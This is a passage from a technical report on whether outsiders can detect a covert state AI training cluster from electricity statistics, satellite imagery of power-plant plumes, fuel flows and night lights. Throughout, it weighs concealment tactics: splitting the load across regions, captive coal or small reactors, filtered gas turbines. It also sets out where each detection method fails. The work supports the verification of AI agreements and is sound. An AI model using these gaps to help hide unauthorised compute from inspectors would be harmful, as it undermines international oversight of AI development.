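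All these checks need reported output for comparison. Howe and Varadhan note that in March 2026 China stopped publishing monthly curtailment figures by province. The weather method depends more on monthly data on capacity and running hours, which were still available that summer. China's published average for running hours covers only plants of 6 MW and above, according to pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026).

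### Power stations outside the grid

A state that can't rely on surplus power might build its own power plants, either as backup for calm or dry months or to run the whole cluster. Such captive generation is often missing from statistics for innocent reasons. China's monthly output figures omit rooftop solar panels and smaller solar farms and capture only about half of solar generation, according to Carbon Brief's *China’s clean energy pushes coal to record-low 53% share of power* (2024). As a result, recorded consumption for May 2024 was 775 TWh but recorded output was only 718 TWh, which is physically impossible.

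However, a covert cluster could not easily use that gap. To supply 2.6 TWh a year, the state would need about 1,700 MW of solar panels, covering roughly 20 to 30 square kilometres. A farm that size would be immediately visible to satellites, even if its output were left out of the statistics. Splitting it into plants smaller than 6 MW would require about 280 of them, plus power lines to connect them.

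Gas turbines are quick to install and take up little space. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes how xAI ran 20 gas turbines without permits at its Colossus site in Memphis while waiting for its full grid connection. The authorities did not find the turbines in any statistical return. Campaigners paid for flights over the site, and a separate satellite study measured a 79 per cent rise in peak pollution nearby. ARI points out that no American law makes data centres report their energy use in a standard form. But the campaigners knew where Colossus was, and a covert cluster's turbines might look like those of any factory. To run 300 MW of simple-cycle turbines, the state would need about 2 million cubic metres of gas a day, which usually requires a pipeline.

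Steelworks, smelters and chemical plants often have their own coal units, and a cluster inside the fence of such a plant would be harder to pick out than one in an empty field. The state might not have to build a power station. Qin and Shearer found that Chinese coal plants ran for an average of 1,998 hours in the first half of 2026, or 46 per cent of the time. A factory's own 1,000 MW station running at that level could raise its average output from 460 to 760 MW to supply the cluster, using the same chimneys and coal yard but burning more coal.

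A new captive coal station would be easier to find. Global Energy Monitor, the research group Shearer works for, maps every coal unit of 30 MW or more that it can identify worldwide, whether or not the unit supplies the public grid. Ten or eleven units just below 30 MW could power the cluster and stay off that list, but they would stand in a row beside a coal pile receiving at least 3,000 tonnes a day.

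Small nuclear reactors, which Scher and Thiergart raise as a possible covert supply, avoid nearly all of these signs. They make no smoke and use so little fuel that outsiders could learn almost nothing from deliveries. The cluster would need about 7 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year, compared with about a million tonnes of coal. If the reactor belonged to the military, its output would probably never reach the statistics office. But a reactor that supplies 300 MW of electricity also gives off about 600 MW of waste heat, and the cluster turns that 300 MW into heat as well. A river, the sea or cooling towers near the site would have to carry away about 900 MW continuously.

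## Could the load be split among regions to stay unnoticed?

The state could split the reference cluster into ten sites of 30 MW in ten regions, each using 0.26 TWh a year. A Chinese bitcoin miner did this on a far smaller scale, spreading his machines so that no site stood out on the grid, according to NBC Washington.

### Training one model at several sites

Unlike mining machines, chips that train an AI model together have to keep exchanging results, which used to confine them to one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were each trained across more than one data centre, though the companies have not published the distances. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has since linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to run as one system.

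Microsoft relies on dedicated optical fibre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a much larger case, a 10,000 MW training run split among 23 American sites along 4,800 km of fibre. Each site would hold a copy of the model and process its own share of the data, and the sites would combine their results about every five seconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the buildings, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

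Sites can also exchange results less often, which allows slower links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that lets each site train on its own and merge its results with the others without waiting for them, and reports models about as good as those from ordinary training. Google DeepMind used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters in four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 구글, 학습·추론 모두 효율로 승부…AI 인프라 판 흔든다* (2026). That is a small model. (Meta's largest Llama 4 has 2 trillion parameters.)

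The ordinary internet is a poorer way to connect the sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained over it used about 1,000 times less computing than the leading models of the time. Even with methods that reduce the traffic between sites, training at eight sites instead of one lowered quality about as much as losing a third of the computing.

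A state with good fibre could probably run the reference cluster at ten sites, though this would take more engineering work and lose some computing capacity. AI companies still prefer single campuses where they can get enough power.

### The arithmetic of ten regions

Suppose a state splits a load *P* evenly among *N* regions, and analysts know each region's residual to within an error *s*. Any one region then has a detection ratio of

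*P* / (*N* × *s*)

If the analysts add up the residuals of all the regions, the whole load is back in the sum. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error of the sum grows only with the square root of *N*, and the ratio becomes

*P* / (*s* × √*N*)

Suppose a country has ten regions that each use 50 TWh a year, with an error of 0.5 per cent, or 0.25 TWh, in each. If a cluster using 2.6 TWh a year were all in one region, its load would be 10.4 times the error there, and analysts could hardly miss it. If the load were split evenly among the ten regions, it would be only 1.04 times the error in each. An alarm set at three times the error would then go off in any given region about one year in forty.

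The pooled ratio is 2.6 / (0.25 × 3.16), or 3.3, which is about a third of 10.4. The same alarm on the pooled figure would go off in about three years out of five. Splitting the load hides it from analysts who look at regions one at a time, but it can't reduce the signal in the national total, which includes all 2.6 TWh however many sites the cluster has.

That calculation depends on the errors being independent, and many are not. The same type of meter may read low everywhere, or a hot summer may raise household demand in every region by more than the analysts allowed for. If the errors of any two regions have a correlation ρ (0 when they are unrelated, 1 when they always move together), the error of the sum is

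*s* × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between regions | Error of the sum (TWh) | Pooled detection ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.79 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.04 |

Even a weak correlation between regional errors removes much of the benefit of pooling. In the last row, pooling has no benefit, and the national error is 0.5 per cent of 500 TWh, the same percentage as in each region. China's provincial energy figures probably had strongly correlated errors in the years that Guan and colleagues studied, because officials in many provinces had the same reasons to overstate output.

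Errors in the recorded flows between regions cancel when the regional residuals are added together. If the recorded flow from region A to region B is 0.2 TWh too high, A's residual will be 0.2 TWh too low and B's will be 0.2 TWh too high. Comparing year-to-year changes also removes constant errors that the regions share, such as meter errors, but not the effect of a hot summer.

Bad data from a single region can also make the total unreliable. If nine regions have errors of 0.25 TWh but the tenth has an error of 2 TWh, the error of the sum rises to 2.1 TWh and the ratio of load to error falls to 1.2. Analysts could leave that region out, and the other nine would still have 2.3 TWh of the load and a combined error of 0.75 TWh, a ratio of 3.1. But this works only if the state split the load evenly. A state that knew which region had the least accurate data, or could stop publishing that region's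 balance, would put more of the cluster there.

China would gain little by splitting the load because its provinces are so large. If the whole cluster were in one average province, its load would be only 1.6 times the error in that province's statistics. Adding up all 31 provinces would give a ratio of about 0.3, even if their errors were independent.

### How well small sites blend in

Even if the load goes unnoticed in regional totals, a supplier's billing system lists each large customer separately and satellites photograph each building, so smaller sites also have to pass as something else. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what a computing site of 10,000, 1,000 or 100 H100-equivalents has to blend in with. If built with H100s, the reference cluster would have about 160,000 of them, and dividing that by the size of each site gives the number of sites in the second column.

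| Each site | Sites needed | Data centres at least that large, worldwide | Other customers with a similar steady load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, 10 MW | 16 | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, bitcoin mines |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents, 1 MW | 160 | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 H100-equivalents, 0.1 MW | 1,600 | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-sized businesses, millions of them in the United States alone |

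(The megawatts are their round numbers; the draw at the meter would be nearly twice as high.)

The company supplying a steady 10 MW load can notice it, but the load could equally belong to a paper mill. Inspectors with the company's records could visit a few hundred such customers. At 0.1 MW per site, they would learn almost nothing from the bills. Outside analysts seldom have these records, because the suppliers would have to hand them over.

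Analysts can search satellite images without anyone's cooperation, and they look mostly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are normal only on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units look like those on millions of shops and offices.

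Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that. They take the threshold from a single piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten say the result does not set a lower limit on what others could find. An intelligence agency with sharper images might do better.

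They are less confident about deliberately concealed sites, and think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. The ten 30 MW sites, with about 16,000 H100s each, are near the bottom of that range.

### What the state has to add

Each extra site needs its own building, grid connection, transformers and cooling, and people to install and repair the chips. According to Epoch AI's study of the 23 sites, an ordinary company would have to get different permits in each place, find skilled workers and materials locally, and rely on network links that can fail and interrupt the training. A covert project would also leave ten suppliers, instead of one, with a large customer whose business they could not explain.

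Smaller sites may also get power sooner. Epoch AI reports that American requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. Linking the sites need not involve much digging, since many countries already have unused fibre in the ground. Kryś and colleagues cite analysis suggesting that large American cloud companies could train models across long distances on such fibre.

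Splitting the load among regions doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, and probably increases it, because split training wastes some of the computing. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips worldwide have no traceable owner. The reference cluster would need the equivalent of about a sixth of them.

Whether splitting the load raises the risk of exposure depends on how each site's risk changes with its size. Suppose each site has an independent 2 per cent chance each year that somebody gives it away. The chance that at least one is exposed in a year is then 2 per cent for a single site, 18 per cent for ten and 96 per cent for 160. But if a site a tenth of the size carries a tenth of the risk, splitting the load among ten sites does not raise the risk.

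Published work suggests that splitting a cluster among regions could make it either easier or harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, expects the total workforce to grow substantially, because a small team can run one secure data centre but not hundreds of scattered ones, and anyone in the larger workforce might report the cluster. However, a technician who services one small site may not know what it is for, and would then be less of a danger to the state.

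### MIRI's case that a dispersed network would come to light

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose governance team has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft would require states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A violator could stay under that limit by spreading chips over tiny sites, but would need about 10,000 of them for the reference cluster.

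MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that such a network would very probably be found. When the agreement starts, the parties would locate and begin tracking most existing AI chips, leaving few to hide. Technicians would have to visit each of the network's tens of thousands of sites to set it up and maintain it, and the agreement would reward and protect anyone who reported the network. The United States and China could also demand inspections at short notice, and evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the rest.

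This argument is good against a company or a criminal group but weaker against a government. Rahman's paper, published a month later, rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against non-state groups but not very effective against states, because a foreign programme can't easily reach people who work on a government's secret project at home. It gives chip registries and short-notice inspections a medium rating against states. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic, since the data links between small sites can pass for ordinary use. He also warns that newer training methods keep running after losing some of their sites, so inspectors would do best to visit many at once.

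Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that fears about splitting training across sites were overstated, partly because only around a dozen companies own the data centres that matter. That is reassuring about companies, but it doesn't help much if the state that is cheating owns the data centres.

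*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if split training made dangerous models possible on permitted small clusters. They could require smaller clusters to be registered, but then they would have to track far more sites, and more intrusively.

MIRI's argument also covers only splitting the load across thousands of sites. Ten sites need perhaps a few hundred trusted staff, and a government that can keep one plant secret might manage ten. But each site would draw 30 MW and have the cooling equipment that is easiest to spot in satellite images. To keep each site's metered load below 10 MW, the state would need more than 30 sites. Getting it down to 1 MW would take 300 sites, each with its own grid connection, and a crew travelling between them.

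## Can outsiders work out consumption from power stations and fuel?

However the state divides up the cluster, its power stations still have to generate the extra 2.6 TWh. Analysts who distrust the official generation figures can try to produce their own, in five steps:

1. List the country's power stations from public inventories and satellite images.
2. Estimate how much each one generated during the year.
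3. Add imports and subtract exports, using the neighbours' figures.
4. Subtract grid losses.
5. Subtract every use of electricity that they can estimate without the state's help.

What remains is the residual, as in the official accounts, except that the state can't shrink it by changing a number in a return.

Outsiders can identify power stations more easily than they can estimate their output. Global Energy Monitor and others publish inventories of coal and gas plants with their locations and capacities, and anyone can check an entry against a satellite image. But a 1,000 MW station can generate anything from nothing to 8.8 TWh a year, depending on its capacity factor, which is its actual output divided by what it would produce at full power all year.

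Most countries don't publish output for individual power plants. The World Resources Institute's *Estimating Power Plant Generation in the Global Power Plant Database* fills this gap with a statistical model that uses each plant's size and fuel and the country's average generation per megawatt for that fuel. The error stayed high for gas plants, especially small ones. A model like this also can't expose a false national total, because the country averages come from that total.

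### The reference cluster on coal

This estimate assumes that coal plants supply the whole cluster. A plant that turns 38 per cent of its fuel's heat into electricity needs about 9.5 megajoules of heat to generate a kilowatt-hour (3.6 megajoules). Energy statisticians, above all in China, count coal in tonnes of "standard coal", which holds 29.3 megajoules per kilogram. The plant therefore burns 0.32 kilograms of standard coal per kilowatt-hour, and a very efficient one (43 per cent) burns 0.29.

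Powering the cluster with coal for a year takes about 0.8 million tonnes of standard coal, or roughly a million tonnes of the lower-grade coal that power stations burn. This emits between 2.1 and 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the upper figure works out to 270 tonnes an hour. Gas plants would emit 110 to 165 tonnes an hour for the same power, depending on the type of turbine.

### Reading output from water vapour

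Many coal plants have equipment that releases visible water vapour. Natural-draught cooling towers, the tall curved ones, evaporate water to remove waste heat. Wet scrubbers spray the exhaust to remove sulphur dioxide, leaving it so damp that a white plume trails from the chimney. A plant generally releases more vapour when it generates more electricity.

Couture, Alvara and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes*, estimated plants' output from satellite images of their plumes. They took images from three satellite systems and matched each image with the plant's reported output at that moment. Their training plants, 99 with scrubbers and 74 with cooling towers, were in the United States, Europe and Australia, where such reports are public. They trained machine-learning models to estimate the capacity factor from a single image, and a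 second set of models to combine a month of images into a 30-day average. Multiplying that average by the plant's capacity and the number of hours gives the electricity generated, which can be added up over a year.

They then compared the results with reported output at 236 plants in 17 countries over four years. The typical error was 1.75 TWh per plant per year. If one station supplied the reference cluster and left that power out of its reported output, the missing 2.6 TWh would be 1.5 times the typical error, too little to detect reliably.

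The models' accuracy varies by place. They beat a national average for the fuel in the United States and India, but not in Australia or at European plants outside the training set. The satellites pass over in mid-morning, so the models can misjudge a plant that generates most in the evening. This matters less for the cluster's own demand, which is the same at every hour. Hot, dry air also makes vapour harder to see. Couture and colleagues discarded all scrubber images taken at 32 °C or above, so few usable ones remain for a hot country. A plant with sea-water cooling and no scrubber has no vapour plume for the models to detect. The comparison also included no Chinese or Russian plants, so the error there could be larger.

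### Climate TRACE

Climate TRACE, a coalition that publishes emissions estimates for individual sites around the world, uses these models. According to WattTime's *Climate TRACE*, the project began in 2019, when two of the founding groups won a grant from Google's charitable arm to monitor power stations from space in regions with no public data.

*Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which gives monthly figures with a lag of about two months. That is far quicker than the IEA's complete balances for countries outside the agency. The paper reports an average error of 1.25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year across 7,163 power plants. The reference cluster's 2.4 million tonnes would be nearly twice that. But the average includes many small plants, which can only have small errors, and the error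 is probably larger for a station big enough to take on an extra 300 MW.

The vapour method covers only 4 per cent of the world's fuel-burning power plants, although those produce about 43 per cent of the sector's carbon dioxide. For the rest, Climate TRACE multiplies capacity by the average capacity factor for that fuel in that country. Anyone can calculate such an average from national data on generation and installed capacity, such as the series that Ember's *Data Methodology* covers. But if the host state takes 2.6 TWh off its reported generation, the average falls, and so do the estimates for all the plants that rely on it. Lancellotti and colleagues reviewed 20 global emissions datasets and found that all of them used some self-reported data.

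An outside study, *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (2024), compared the 2019 American figures in an earlier Climate Trace release with a separate estimate that its authors had calibrated against measurements of the air. The two methods gave different results.

| Plants | Number | Average difference | Spread (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated with AI models | 65 | −1.1% | 46.4% |
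| Estimated from average capacity factors | 1,726 | −50.0% | 117.7% |

The AI estimates were nearly right on average because errors at different plants mostly cancelled out, but errors of a third or more were common at individual plants. Analysts looking for a covert cluster need either accurate estimates for individual plants or a total accurate enough for 2.6 TWh to stand out.

### Measuring the exhaust gases

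Carbon dioxide is a more direct sign of output than vapour, because a plant's emissions are nearly proportional to the fuel it burns and ordinary filters don't remove them. The gas absorbs sunlight at certain infrared wavelengths, so a satellite can map where the air holds more of it than usual. Analysts then add up the extra gas in the plume and allow for how fast the wind was carrying it away:

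emission rate = wind speed × extra CO₂ in the plume / length of the plume

For example, if a plume 2 km long contains 50 tonnes of extra carbon dioxide and the wind is blowing at 10.8 km an hour, the plant is emitting 50 × 10.8 / 2 = 270 tonnes an hour, the same as the reference cluster's coal plant.

Cusworth, Thorpe and colleagues (2023), in *Two years of satellite-based carbon dioxide emission quantification*, used two instruments in orbit to estimate carbon dioxide emissions from more than 30 coal-fired plants in 2021 and 2022. Where they could compare the estimates with measurements taken in the chimneys, the two agreed on average to within 27 per cent for PRISMA, an Italian satellite, and 30 per cent for OCO-3, an instrument on the International Space Station.

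Measured emissions from one of the plants, at Baotou in Inner Mongolia, averaged 270 tonnes of CO2 an hour, so satellites can detect a plant of the size that the cluster needs. But PRISMA detected a plume in only two of its five clear views of Baotou, and in half of its images across all the plants. Measurements at Hekinan in Japan ranged from 720 to 8,350 tonnes an hour, and emitting the higher amount would take over 9,000 MW of coal power, more than any coal station in the world has. Two years of observations were not enough to estimate annual averages to within 15 per cent.

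Nelson, Cusworth and colleagues, in *Comparing Point Source CO2 Emission Rate Estimates*, found errors of a similar size when they compared OCO-3 with EMIT, another instrument on the space station. Of the 19 estimates they could check, 15 were within 37 per cent. Where there were several sources, EMIT's totals were 42 per cent lower than OCO-3's, probably because EMIT missed the smaller sources.

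Duren, Cusworth and colleagues (2025), in *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system*, predict that the satellite Tanager-1, launched in August 2024, can detect a source of 10 to 19 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour in good conditions. Older satellites that map the gas over whole regions needed a source of about 1,600 tonnes an hour. The cluster's coal plant would emit at least 14 times Tanager-1's detection limit, and a gas plant at least 5 times. Carbon Mapper, the non-profit group that publishes Tanager's results, reported a plume of 305 tonnes an hour in Vietnam in June 2026, and had earlier identified two gas-fired plants in a single image of Bahrain.

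Detecting a plume is still easier than measuring a year's output, because each image captures only one moment, in daylight and without much cloud. A dozen images are a poor guide to the yearly total of a plant that follows the grid's demand, since it may run at half power in the morning and full power at dusk. They might be enough for a plant that serves only a cluster, which runs at almost constant power.

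Satellites can also track nitrogen dioxide. It forms in hot flames and breaks down within hours, so its plumes stand out against clean air better than carbon dioxide plumes. *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data* (2025) combines data on both gases, using simulated plumes around Berlin and real observations of 71 power plants.

Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, applied the method to the gas turbines in Mississippi that power the AI site Colossus 2. NOx is nitrogen dioxide plus nitric oxide, which turns into nitrogen dioxide in the air. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the United States every hour in daylight. To bring out the plume, they rotated two weeks of images so that the wind always blew the same way, averaged them, and subtracted the pollution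 from before the turbines arrived. The method underestimated emissions by a factor of about 1.8 at seven power plants with chimney instruments, so they scaled their results up to correct for this.

The turbines were first detected in December 2025, when they were emitting 530 ± 220 kilograms of NOx an hour. After February 2026 the average was 870 kilograms an hour, about 19 times what the site's permit for 41 permanent turbines allows. Most of the turbines running were temporary and lacked the catalytic filters the permit requires.

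At the measured rate, 300 MW of unfiltered turbines would emit about 280 kilograms an hour. That is only 1.3 times the random error of a two-week estimate, so confirming it would take several months of data. If the operator fitted filters, the satellite would detect nothing, since Gauld and colleagues calculate that even the whole site would have been undetectable at its permitted rate. A utility's gas-fired station 1.5 km away emitted only about 20 kilograms an hour. So a missing plume is no evidence that a gas plant is idle, and someone who doesn't know which filters are running can't convert a plume's size into megawatts.

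### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants emit neither gas, but their output is easier to estimate because most reactors run close to full power until they stop to refuel, every year or two. Analysts mainly need to count the days when a reactor was off. Vapour over a cooling tower shows that the reactor is running. At plants cooled by a river or the sea, satellites with thermal cameras can detect the warm water that a running reactor discharges.

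A 1,000 MW reactor that runs for 330 days generates 7.9 TWh. If analysts know the length of the shutdown to within five days (0.12 TWh) and the average power while running to within 2 per cent (0.16 TWh), the combined error is 0.2 TWh. The reference cluster uses 13 times that much. To hide its supply, the state would have to claim that the reactor was shut for about 110 days longer than it was, even though its cooling towers would have been giving off steam during that time. This method works less well where reactors change their output to follow demand, as many do in France, and it doesn't work for a reactor that outsiders don't know about.

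### Counting the fuel

Analysts can also start from the fuel and skip the individual plants. For coal:

electricity = (coal mined + imports − exports − coal added to stockpiles − coal burned elsewhere) × energy per tonne × efficiency

Each term has its own error. In a country that uses 100 TWh a year and gets 60 TWh of it from coal, analysts might know the tonnage that went to power stations to within 3 per cent, the energy per tonne to within 3 per cent, and the average efficiency of 38 per cent to within one percentage point, or 2.6 per cent. These errors combine to about 5 per cent, or 3 TWh, which is a little more than the cluster uses. This estimate of the error is optimistic wherever the tonnage comes from government figures, which can be unreliable, as China's coal figures proved to be.

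At a single plant, the coal itself is easier to follow. A 1,000 MW station running at 60 per cent of capacity burns about 5,800 tonnes a day, and supplying the cluster as well would raise that to nearly 9,000. If each train carries 7,000 tonnes, three more would arrive every week. Frequent satellite images could reveal the extra trains, but not at a plant that gets its coal by conveyor from a neighbouring mine. Errors in estimating the coal heap's volume from its shadow matter less, because only its size at the start and end of the year affects the annual total. A 10 per cent error in a 200,000-tonne heap is 20,000 tonnes, about 2 per cent of the cluster's annual coal use.

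Imported gas is easier to count, because the pipeline operator across the border has its own meter and outsiders can track liquefied gas tankers. It is harder to work out how much electricity the gas produced, because a simple turbine turns about 35 to 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, while a plant that also uses the exhaust heat can reach 60 per cent. Homes and factories burn gas too, and a cold winter can raise their use by more than the cluster's turbines would need.

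### Putting a whole country together

The table below works through all five steps for the country that uses 100 TWh. The errors for losses and for each type of consumption are guesses at how accurately a competent team might estimate them without the state's data.

| Entry | Amount (TWh) | How analysts estimate it | Error (TWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 coal plants | +60 | Vapour, with an error of 1.75 TWh at each plant | 6.1 |
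| Hydropower | +20 | River flow and rainfall | 2.0 |
| Two nuclear reactors | +16 | Days of operation | 0.3 |
| Net imports | +4 | Neighbours' meters | 0.1 |
| Grid losses | −8 | Loss rates of earlier years | 1.0 |
| Industry | −40 | Output of metals, cement and chemicals, times electricity per tonne | 2.0 |
| Homes | −30 | Population, appliances and weather | 2.0 |
| Services and other uses | −22 | Floor space and number of workers | 2.2 |
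| **Residual** | **0** | | **7.4** |

The reference cluster would add 2.6 TWh to a residual with an error of 7.4 TWh, a ratio of 0.35. Using the fuel count for the coal plants instead of vapour lowers the error to 5.2 TWh and raises the ratio to 0.5.

Official accounts with an error of 0.5 per cent would give a ratio of more than 5 in the same country. The independent estimate, which does not rely on the state's figures, is about 15 times less precise. It could reveal that a government had invented or hidden more than about 22 TWh, the consumption of eight clusters. Comparing one year with the next would be somewhat more precise, since the models' errors for a given plant will probably be similar each year.

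Better satellites would be of limited help, because analysts would still have to work out who used the electricity. Even if they knew the output of every power station exactly, the error would still be 3.7 TWh and the ratio 0.7. Analysts have to estimate each group's use from proxies. A tonne of aluminium or cement takes a fairly predictable amount of electricity, so industrial output is a good guide where outsiders can measure it. Household use depends on the weather and on how many people have bought air conditioners. Use by offices, shops and declared data centres is the hardest to estimate.

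### Where it works and where it fails

How well outsiders can work out the cluster's consumption depends heavily on how many power stations could be supplying it. The next table assumes that each station generates about 5 TWh a year and that errors are independent between stations. It covers generation only, so any uncertainty about consumption would lower the ratios further.

| Source of the cluster's power | Error in estimated generation (TWh) | Cluster's use divided by the error |
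| --- | --- | --- |
| A dedicated 300 MW coal plant, from CO₂ plumes with a 27% error | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| One station that also supplies the grid, from vapour | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Four such stations | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 40 stations, about one average Chinese province | 11 | 0.2 |
| 1,200 stations, about all of China's coal power | 61 | 0.04 |

Even these low ratios make the method look better than it is in China. If the models underestimated every Chinese plant's output by 3 per cent, perhaps because operators there run their scrubbers differently, the national total would be about 180 TWh too low, and averaging over plants would not correct it.

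A dedicated plant is the best case for analysts because they have no other customers to subtract. Evidence that a power station is running with no known user is enough, even without an accurate figure. This partly makes up for the electricity balance's inability to detect a cluster and a power plant that are both off the grid. According to Duren and colleagues, Tanager-1 can image about 250,000 square kilometres a day on average, and Carbon Mapper processes every image for plumes. In principle, one satellite could cover a country the size of Spain in two days, though clouds and its orbit would stretch that to weeks or months. Most of the plumes would come from power stations, cement works and steel mills that are already mapped, leaving a short list to look at more closely. That list would not include a small reactor, which emits no carbon dioxide plume.

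Small, isolated grids are the next best case for analysts. An island might, for example, generate 20 TWh a year from imported gas at three power stations. Analysts could count the gas arriving at its only terminal and would probably know what kind of turbines burn it, so they might be able to estimate generation to within 0.7 TWh. They could also list most of the large customers. The cluster would raise gas imports by about 13 per cent, an increase that would need explaining if the island had no new factories. A remote region of a larger country can be nearly as good if few power lines connect it to the rest, but analysts would need to know how much power those lines carried.

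On a large mixed grid, the method fails because the grid operator doesn't assign particular stations to particular customers, and better instruments won't fix this soon. When the cluster switches on, dozens of plants each produce slightly more. An extra 300 MW spread over forty 1,000 MW stations raises each one's capacity factor by less than 0.01, while the error in Couture and colleagues' yearly estimates of that factor was 0.12 to 0.24, depending on the region.

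## What can satellite images of night lights show?

The electricity use of homes, shops and offices is hard to estimate because they produce no goods that outsiders can measure, but they do light their rooms and streets after dark. Satellites have recorded that light over almost every inhabited place for more than thirty years, and the host state can't alter the readings.

### The sensors

The longest record comes from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), which the US Air Force built to spot clouds by moonlight. Its satellites also picked up the lights of towns, and a digital archive begins in 1992. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) explains how American government scientists make yearly maps from these images. Each satellite passes over every place once a night, between 8:30 and 10 p.m. local time. The scientists discard nights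 with cloud, bright moonlight, late sunsets in summer, northern lights or forest fires. They then average the remaining nights, about 39 a year, for each pixel, which covers 0.86 square kilometres at the equator.

Each pixel gets a brightness value from 0 to 63, so a city centre already at 63 stays there even if its lighting doubles. Only 0.1 per cent of pixels are saturated, but they are mostly in rich, dense places that use a lot of electricity. The sensor's sensitivity also changed from time to time, and the data don't include the setting, so a reading of 40 in one year may not mean the same brightness as 40 in the next. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson, reviewing the data for economists, warn that such features can spoil comparisons over time and results for small or rural areas.

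The newer sensor is the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), flown on American weather satellites since 2011. It detects light with wavelengths of 0.5 to 0.9 micrometres, from green to near infrared, and has a resolution of about 740 metres. It passes over at about 1:30 a.m. According to Cities at Night's *How use VIIRS Data*, the sensor doesn't saturate, so analysts can follow changes even in bright city centres. *ReGNL* (2022) cites a comparison in which the relationship between light and economic output was twice as noisy in DMSP data as in VIIRS data.

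NASA turns the VIIRS readings into a daily product called Black Marble, on a grid with cells about 460 metres wide at the equator. Wang, Román and colleagues (2024), in *Black Marble User Guide (Collection 2.0)*, give the correction. Leaving out a small term for light that bounces between the ground and the air, it is

artificial light = [(light at the sensor − light scattered by the air) / share that passes through the air − reflected moonlight] / share that escapes the tree cover

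The Moon is up for about half of the lunar cycle when the satellite passes. To correct for moonlight, NASA calculates how much reaches the ground and uses daytime images, normally from 16 days, to work out how much the ground reflects. Snow reflects far more than soil, so the same street lamps look brighter in winter, and the monthly and yearly maps separate snowy and snow-free periods. On cloudy nights the software fills the gap with the last good reading and flags it, so an analyst who ignored the flag could mistake an old reading for a new one.

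Black Marble can detect very small amounts of light if the surroundings are dark. At 2 a.m. on 2 March 2017, a team in Puerto Rico used a steady lamp to shine about 16 watts of light onto a 30-square-metre reflector on farmland. The brightness recorded by VIIRS rose by about 0.43 nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian (the sensor's usual unit, called "units" below), close to the 0.45 the team had intended.

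### From light to electricity

Researchers usually relate light to electricity with a regression on logarithms:

ln(light) = *a* + *b* × ln(electricity use) + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect absorbs lasting differences between countries, such as a preference for bright streets, and the year effect absorbs changes that affect every country, such as a new satellite. The elasticity *b* is the percentage change in light that goes with a 1 per cent change in electricity use. Other studies put electricity use on the left and light on the right, so the equation predicts consumption directly.

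Henderson and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.49, so a country that used 10 per cent more electricity was typically about 5 per cent brighter. The regression explained 56 per cent of the variation within countries over time (an R² of 0.56). Year effects probably explained much of that, because when they related economic output to light in the same way, the R² was 0.77 with year effects and only 0.21 for light alone.

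Night lights correlate more closely with electricity use in comparisons between regions. *Exploring the Relation between NPP-VIIRS Nighttime Lights and Carbon Footprint, Population Growth* (2023) cites Shi and colleagues, who in 2014 found R² values of up to 0.8 between VIIRS light and electricity use or economic output in China. Large provinces use more electricity and have more lamps, so any measure of size would give a fairly high R².

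An R² of 0.8 still leaves a large error in terawatt-hours. The typical error is √(1 − 0.8), or 45 per cent, of the standard deviation between regions. If Chinese provinces, which average 334 TWh, had a standard deviation of 200 TWh, the typical error for one province would be about 90 TWh, the consumption of 34 reference clusters.

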